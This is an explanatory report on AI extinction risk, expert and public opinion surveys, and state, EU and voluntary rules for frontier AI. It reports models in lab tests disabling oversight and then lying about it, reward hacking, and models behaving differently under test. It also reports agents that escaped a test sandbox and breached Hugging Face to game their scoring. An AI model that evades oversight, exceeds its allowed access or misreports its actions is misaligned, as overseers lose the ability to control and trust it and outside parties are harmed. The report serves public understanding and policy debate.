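# What policy against AI extinction risk would mean for the public, and what people need to know before it is enacted

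## What danger are these policies meant to prevent?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. Computer scientists have discussed the possibility for decades. The idea reached a much wider public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released its *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories of the one-sentence statement declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as signatories. Both hold the Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run two of the leading AI companies, also signed.

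The organisers kept the statement short to make it easier for experts to voice the concern in public, so it gives no probability and proposes no policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counts the signatures as a reason to take the warnings seriously, since many signatories work independently of the industry, but does not treat any of its own disaster scenarios as inevitable. That seems about right, because a signature shows that an expert is worried but doesn't give the reasons.

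The danger starts with how companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Engineers run huge amounts of text, images and other data through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, and an automatic procedure adjusts the connections between the units to reduce errors in the output. The model's behaviour comes from this process rather than from instructions that engineers write line by line. Developers cannot fully predict or control that behaviour, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 government summit. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which take actions on a computer with little human supervision instead of only answering questions. Superintelligence, a further step that has not yet been reached, is AI that exceeds human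 ability across nearly all mental tasks.

### Misuse and loss of control

In a misuse scenario, someone who wants to do great harm but lacks the skill gets the missing expertise from a capable AI model, obtains materials, and makes a weapon that spreads damage faster than others can respond. The evidence is better for the early steps than for the later ones. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can already provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials still holds novices back. Misuse is further along in computer attacks, where criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI in their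 operations. Even a weapon that killed millions would fall far short of causing extinction, which would require a further step that has no precedent.

Loss of control could happen without anyone acting maliciously. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A system would have to be able to escape correction and behave in ways that exploit that ability, and people would have to put it where its actions matter.

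Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intended, and they have traced the problem to ordinary causes. A developer may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. A model may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In a related failure called reward hacking, a model finds a shortcut that scores well on a test without doing the task the test is supposed to measure.

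This kind of error is harmless in a game about coins, but it could be dangerous in a system that can plan over long periods, conceal what it is doing and reach the internet, bank accounts or power grids. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then given false accounts of what they had done. If a far more capable system did this successfully, people might not discover the error until they could no longer shut the system down. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* recounts an interview in which Hinton described what could follow, including engineered viruses, devastating cyberattacks and chaos that an AI could cause "just by talking to people".

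People can also lose control gradually. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Similarly, David Krueger, who heads a non-profit called Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times for *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people already delegate decisions to AI, including some about whom to kill in war, and that each delegation hands over some power. The two routes can also combine, since a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control.

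### What experts estimate

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 people, excluding those who had received the invitation by mistake.

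AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median (middle) answer was 10%. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that answers to the same question in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Across three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

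The question also covers disempowerment, which people could survive, and its main version sets no date, so the result does not mean that experts see a 10% chance that everyone dies. The result is also a collection of judgements. When an insurer says that a driver has a 5% chance of an accident this year, it bases the figure on records of many similar drivers, but no comparable records exist for this risk. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

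Judgements of this kind depend on the wording of the question. The survey's respondents put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they put an even chance on it by 2098. If a change of wording can move a date by 56 years, it is unwise to rely on the difference between a 10% risk and an 18% one.

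The answers also depend on who responds. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a version of the extinction question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are not a random sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes selection and framing as familiar weaknesses of expert surveys, and says selection may also favour researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that the extinction question in the 2023 round itself promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods argues that critics have underestimated the survey's robustness, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the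 steps they took in 2023 to reduce and measure bias. In the latest round, the researchers suspect that staff of the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

Some of those staff have estimated the risk themselves. The Los Angeles Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. In interviews recorded by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said they were at least 10%. Palisade found its speakers through personal contacts and admits that they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report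 on the series.

Other alarming figures include disasters far smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts saw a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years from 18 of 24 AI risks. In that paper, an outcome can count as catastrophic if it causes a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars.

A probability also doesn't settle what to do about the risk. When AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

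### The case for worry and the case for doubt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most extreme position, concluding that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. They argue that AI ability need not stop at the human level, that a system able to rewrite itself will not keep pursuing the goals its developers trained into it, and that engineers cannot inspect a trained network to see what it is planning.

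A reader can reject that conclusion and still take the premises seriously. Bengio and colleagues, who are much more cautious, call alignment an open scientific problem. They cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback used to train them. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Societies have learned from accidents with most technologies, but after a permanent loss of control over AI, nobody would be able to apply the lesson.

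Some people close to the work have also warned of the danger. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Soon afterwards, Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Insiders see unreleased systems, but they have also chosen to spend their careers on a technology they think is momentous, and some have a financial interest in making it seem powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another of Palisade's speakers, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

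Sceptics can accept most of the facts about today's AI systems and still deny that these systems lead to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and existential outcomes, and finds the most uncertainty in the step to permanent harm. An argument that AI could cause extinction has to show how a disruption would defeat every safeguard and every later attempt at recovery, and most accounts are vague on this point. For that reason, some people who accept the danger would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict the models.

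In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman questions a different part of the argument. Fears of a sudden takeover usually assume that AI will improve AI at an ever faster rate. Some programs already test and adopt changes to their own code, and some of those changes make them better at making further changes. Klainerman argues that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. The speed of progress matters because people might have only weeks to notice and correct a misaligned system if progress kept accelerating, but decades if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

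Critics in Scientific American also object that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, lost privacy and other harms AI already causes. This objection is about priorities, so it could be correct even if the extinction risk were real. Many researchers seem to rank their worries this way. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

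Until recently, sceptics could also argue that AI agents were too unreliable to escape human control. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to do so, though the worrying behaviours had appeared in rudimentary form in laboratories.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had breached the security of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI later published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had been testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was not meant to have internet access. The models got around that isolation, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then into Hugging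 Face's.

At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents behaved. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. Its main purpose was to find out how the test was scored in order to game it, which made it a case of reward hacking on a very large scale. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

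OpenAI could have known about the behaviour earlier, because it had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff missed or failed to act on several signs of models breaking out of test environments. The outside review covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so it does not fill in that earlier history.

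Other developers soon disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. Anthropic was one of them. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the company's Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

These events weaken the claim that dangerous behaviour appears only in contrived experiments. The agents attacked a real company without being told to, they coordinated in large numbers, and the people running the test did not know. They also did harm without malice, as theorists of misalignment had predicted.

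But the incident was not a full loss of control, because OpenAI and Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and investigators could read the agents' messages afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which appeared in August, still describes the available evidence as showing component capabilities, not as proof that current systems can cause full loss of control. To cause extinction, agents would have to keep running despite determined efforts to shut them down, gain a hold over systems on which people's lives depend, and use it in a way from which humanity could not recover. Nobody has observed any of that. The July breach makes the beginning of such a sequence easier to believe, so it is reasonable to raise one's estimate of the risk, though how far is a matter of judgement.

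## What do people already believe, and what do they want done?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want their government to do more about it. They agree much less on what the government should do, and few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. The fullest recent evidence comes from the United States, where several pollsters asked about AI in the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and amid public warnings from company insiders.

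The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) answered "too quickly". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

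This unease is older than the recent incidents. In 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and Vox reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. More of that unease may now be anger. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 19% of Americans said AI made them angry in late 2024, and 30% said so in August 2026.

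Polls differ widely on how many Americans think AI is moving too fast. In May 2026, 71% told YouGov and The Economist that it was, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). A month earlier, the polling firm Public First found only 44% in a survey for Politico, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). Opinion is unlikely to have moved 27 points in a month. The gap more likely comes from how polls treat people without a firm view. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone picked one, whereas 22% chose "don't know" when Public First asked about a pause in September. If Public First's April question also offered that option, some of the people who say "too fast" in other polls have only a weak opinion.

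### How many people fear extinction?

Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk that it would, and 26% saw a moderate risk. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

Other pollsters report about half as many. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC's release in full. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% said extinction because of AI was likely in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran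 from 29 May to 3 June.

The polls' different answer scales explain most of the difference. The top two answers in the Public First poll add up to 37%, close to ABC's figure. The rest of the 63% chose "moderate", which could mean one chance in a hundred to one person and one in three to another. About a third of American adults seem to think extinction is a serious possibility, and many more won't rule it out. Public First also interviewed people just as the insiders' warnings were making headlines, which may have raised its numbers.

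Extinction came last among the risks in the October poll. Of the respondents, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% of growing inequality. But they were rating how high each risk is, and someone can consistently think that job losses are more likely than extinction and that extinction matters more.

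### Slow, pause or ban

Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' 18 September poll report, *Will AI harm humans?* Most also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. A pause falls between slowing and stopping, and support for it varies widely depending on the question asked.

*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) describes the question that the polling firm Verasight asked in 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published its own survey later that year. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and Common Dreams reported the answers. The table shows these alongside the 2023 poll and Public First's September question.

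| Pollster and date | Choice offered | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, 2023 | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow, 8% speed up | Vox |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist | 67% for, 16% against, 17% unsure | Verasight |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds for | Future of Life Institute |
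| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | The Blaze |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against | Common Dreams |

The strictest policy, a pause combined with a permanent ban, got 20 points more support than a simple pause in the same month. The difference probably comes from how the questions were asked, since it is unlikely that many people oppose a pause unless a ban comes with it. Public First asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, and many chose neither. Data for Progress asked people to support or oppose a single proposal, and respondents tend to agree with a proposal when they are offered no alternative. Among respondents who took a side, 61% backed the pause in the Public First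 poll and 73% backed the combined plan in the Data for Progress poll, which narrows the gap to 12 points. Verasight's wording may also have raised support for its pause, since the question began with "some experts have proposed" and called the measure temporary.

The Future of Life Institute's results suggest that respondents do not draw sharp lines between these policies, and many people who tell pollsters they support a pause may simply want caution. Nearly three-quarters of adults in its survey supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. If everyone answered both questions, more than a third must have endorsed both, although development cannot proceed slowly and halt at the same time. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a nationally representative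 American survey from 2023. Perceived risk and trust in government predicted support for both "soft" regulation, such as slowing development, and "strong" regulation, such as bans.

As reported, none of the choices in the table mentions what people would give up. Some polls about the pace of development did, and most respondents still preferred caution. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The margin was narrower in a Rutgers poll, where 59% preferred strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

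So people do not abandon caution as soon as someone mentions a drawback. But "delayed breakthroughs" describes the drawback very mildly, without mentioning any medicine that would arrive late or any sum that a household would lose. The Axios question also linked speed to mistakes along the way, which made the slow option easier to choose.

### Making people choose

Most adults in the AP-NORC poll rated economic growth, human control, worker protection and the environment as highly important for AI policy. They rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to give up some of one for another, as a government may have to.

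Two political scientists in Sweden, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, designed an experiment around such choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report on 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, whom a survey company questioned in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare, and picked one from each pair. Every proposal had three features:

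- its purpose, which was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- its makers, either government authorities or technology firms
- its reach, either national or international

A computer combined these features at random. If someone prefers a safety proposal from a government to an innovation proposal from technology firms, we can't tell from that one choice whether the purpose or the makers mattered. But over many thousands of choices, safety appears with governments as often as with firms, and with national rules as often as with international ones, so the effects of the other features cancel out. If people still pick the safety proposals more often, safety must be the reason.

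Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety more often than those aimed at innovation, by a gap of 12 percentage points. That figure understates the preference a little, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. When one proposal offered safety and the other innovation, the split works out at roughly 60% to 40% for safety, well short of the 8 in 10 who chose caution in the Fox News poll. Part of the difference comes from the method, since respondents who cared mostly about another feature, or who clicked without reading, move the result towards an even split. Safety still clearly mattered more than the other features. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national ones were only about a quarter as large.

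People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favoured international rules, while Americans showed no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The United States and China lead in AI development, so a worldwide treaty would depend most on them, but their respondents were the least supportive of international rules. Chinese respondents also leaned only slightly towards safety, by a margin that could be due to chance.

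Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents read about surveillance, lost jobs and weapons, but were not asked about extinction. Each set of choices opened with a balanced account of benefits and risks. The preference for international rules was stronger for warfare than for work or policing, possibly because the dangers of military AI cross borders. Extinction would affect every country, so people might want international rules more in that case, but the experiment didn't test this. It also took place before the Hugging Face breach.

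Respondents with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs, the kind of people who usually write the rules, put less weight on safety over innovation than others did. Jack Clark of Anthropic had suspected such a divide between elite and popular opinion in 2023, based on the AI Policy Institute's results.

### Opinion and salience

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people care about. AI's salience is low, even though most voters, when asked, say regulating it is urgent. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported on 28 May that nearly 8 in 10 voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In The Argument's poll, which began the next day, only 6% of voters listed AI as one of their two top issues.

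Respondents can call any number of problems urgent, but if they can list only two, they have to leave others off. It is more surprising that, in The Argument's poll, believing AI will probably end humanity seems to have almost no effect on whether a voter treats it as a priority. Jain reports that 27% of voters thought extinction likely and that 25% thought so without ranking AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both, so roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about one in seventeen voters overall.

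Some respondents may not have meant the answer literally. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggest another reason, that the danger stays theoretical for voters who see no effect in their own lives. The October poll gives this some support, since 57% called AI bad for society but only 49% called it bad for them personally. But in March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Others may feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to the film *Terminator*, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." People respond more firmly to data centres, which they can see and object to locally. In the October poll, 72% opposed a new one in their own community.

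The 6% figure predates the July breach and the September resignations, so AI may rank higher now. If it doesn't, a politician who ignores extinction risk will lose few votes, while groups with money at stake have strong reason to pay attention. In the spring, political groups tied to the AI industry were already spending millions of dollars on the 2026 midterm elections, according to Viral Trends Report.

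Voters can also come to care much more about an issue quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion in the United States. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. He expects a similar shift in public concern if AI starts to do widespread damage. A restriction on AI could likewise poll well as an idea, then lose support when people first notice what they have given up.

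### What a poll can authorise

Polls suggest that the American public would accept stronger rules on AI, such as safety tests or outside audits. In the October poll, two-thirds of Americans and 54% of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had found almost the same overall share, 65%, in February and March. In 2023, 65% of voters supported making developers show that advanced models are safe before release, and 11% opposed it.

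The evidence that people want a pause or a ban is weaker, because their answers depend so much on the question. Even if a solid majority supported a pause, a government still wouldn't know how long it should last, which models it should cover or how much hardship people would accept to keep it going. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, makes the same point about voters who say they would support a universal basic income if AI caused widespread problems. She argues that their answer means little until someone specifies whether the payment is $15,000 or $50,000.

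Support for action on AI does not imply trust in those who would take it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could do a good job of handling AI, and in the October poll about half trusted neither. It is not clear how much this matters. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans who trusted government more were more likely to support slowing or banning AI, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and the general belief that AI needs regulation. Both could be right, since people can easily agree that a technology needs rules without trusting any particular government to halt it. A government that wants to pause AI would therefore be unwise to assume that everyone who favours regulation would support a pause.

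## What would change for ordinary people under rules that let AI development continue?

Most people would notice little difference from day to day. Companies would keep building more capable models, and chatbots would answer most questions as they do now. These rules mainly change what AI companies must write down, what they must tell officials and what the public can look up.

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have passed laws of this kind, and six companies accepted voluntary commitments at the White House in September 2026. The heaviest duties fall on the largest developers. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, and a business that only uses such a model has no duties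 under the act. The compute threshold for the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act is a tenth as high.

| Rules | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | 15 days | Not required | $1 million |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required | $3 million |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $3 million |
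| EU (AI Act) | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No yearly audit, but officials can test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | September 2026, voluntary | None | Yes, by an evaluator the company chooses | None |

### Safety plans and incident reports

A safety plan describes how a company will spot dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do about them. California already makes large developers publish one, along with a report on each new model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Illinois will require plans starting in 2028. No official has to approve the plan. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards but must by law then follow them, and an Illinois developer that breaks its plan faces a fine.

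Anyone can read these plans and compare what different companies promise. Companies may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but in Illinois they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

The plans deal with disasters far smaller than extinction. Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

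Incident reports go to officials, and the public sees very little of them. In California the developer has 15 days to report, according to the legal text on Counsel Stack, with a separate rule for an imminent risk of death. CalMatters notes in its digest of SB 53 that California's public records law does not cover the reports. Illinois also keeps them secret, but starting in January 2029 its officials will send lawmakers a yearly summary that leaves out names. All three states also let members of the public report incidents, although Illinois officials, who must review the companies' reports, are not required to review those from the public.

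Officials might never hear about some of the most informative events. Illinois recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so only the fourth kind could have covered it, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the agents escaped their test environment without deceiving the company. A regulator would surely want to hear about a near miss like that, but it's unclear whether the law would require the company to report it.

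### Insiders, auditors and official testers

Whistleblower protection helps officials learn what a company has left out of its reports. In Illinois, a developer may not punish safety staff for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The public would normally not learn of these concerns unless officials acted on them. These provisions protect reports to government bodies and to certain people inside the company, so an employee who goes to a newspaper cannot rely on them.

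Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and Cooley (2026) confirms that California and New York require none. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and is paid the same fee whatever the audit finds. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

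This kind of audit checks whether the company followed the law and its own plan. A company with a weak plan could pass every year, so passing would not show that its models are safe.

California has chosen to build up the AI auditing profession without yet requiring developers to hire auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 requires the state to set criteria by 2028 for recognising organisations qualified to assess AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

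SB 813 could still affect people who sue an AI company over an injury. A court may treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft favoured companies much more. If an approved body had certified a developer's model, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

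Official testing lets government experts examine a model before the public can use it. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that asks companies for a month of early access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A draft had asked for 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after industry objected, PPC Land reports. The scheme is voluntary and focuses on cybersecurity. People might notice only that new models come out a few weeks later than they otherwise would. Testers would have good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same.

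Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to demand documents from a company, run its own evaluation of the company's general-purpose AI model, and order the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page commitment known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

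- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The Accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also does not require companies to use the same auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass audits that measured different things. The outside auditor reports its findings to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them or to report incidents to anyone.

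In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The Accord has the advantage of speed, since six companies accepted outside evaluation immediately, while the Illinois audits are still more than a year away. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Until then, the public has to take the companies' word that they are keeping their promises.

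On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). This may confuse people, because a government notice about "super intelligence" could concern an ordinary chatbot.

### Licensing before release

Licensing is stricter than anything in these state laws, because a developer needs official approval before it trains or releases a model. Illinois has a rule that resembles licensing but requires only a filing and a fee, not approval. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which only identifies the company, its offices, its owners and its contact people. A company that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day on top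 of the fees it owes.

Under a real licence, the developer would have to convince a regulator, who could refuse, ask for more tests or attach conditions. New medicines reach patients this way. Some models would arrive later and others not at all. People might be able to look up approved models on a public register, though much of the test evidence would probably stay confidential.

Licensing would make the biggest difference when the tests are inconclusive. The company, which now decides for itself whether to go ahead, would have to wait until the regulator was satisfied. The 2023 poll on proof of safety before release suggests that many voters are comfortable with that.

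Deciding when to require a licence is harder. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a licence required only at release would have come too late. A regulator could instead require approval before training, but it would then have to rely on the developer's plans and the behaviour of earlier models, because the new model wouldn't exist yet. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar includes an approval regime as well as a pause.

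### From training to a serious incident

Suppose a large American company that has signed the Accord trains a new chatbot model in 2028 and offers it in Illinois and the EU.

During training, the public learns almost nothing about the model. Illinois requires the company to send officials a confidential summary of any catastrophic risks it has assessed from using its models internally, normally every three months. Under EU law, the company must notify the Commission once the model reaches the compute threshold and must keep technical documentation. The Accord commits the company to monitoring the model's abilities. Someone in Illinois could check whether the company is on the state's list of registered developers and read its general safety plan, but could not find out what the new model can do.

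On release day, users who look can learn more about the model. Illinois law requires the company to publish a report on its website stating what the model is for, what restrictions apply, what the company found when it assessed catastrophic risks, and how far outside evaluators took part. The company must also give people a way to contact it. EU law adds a public summary of the training data, but most of the safety documentation goes to officials. The Accord adds nothing for users to read. People who dislike what they find can complain to the company or choose another product.

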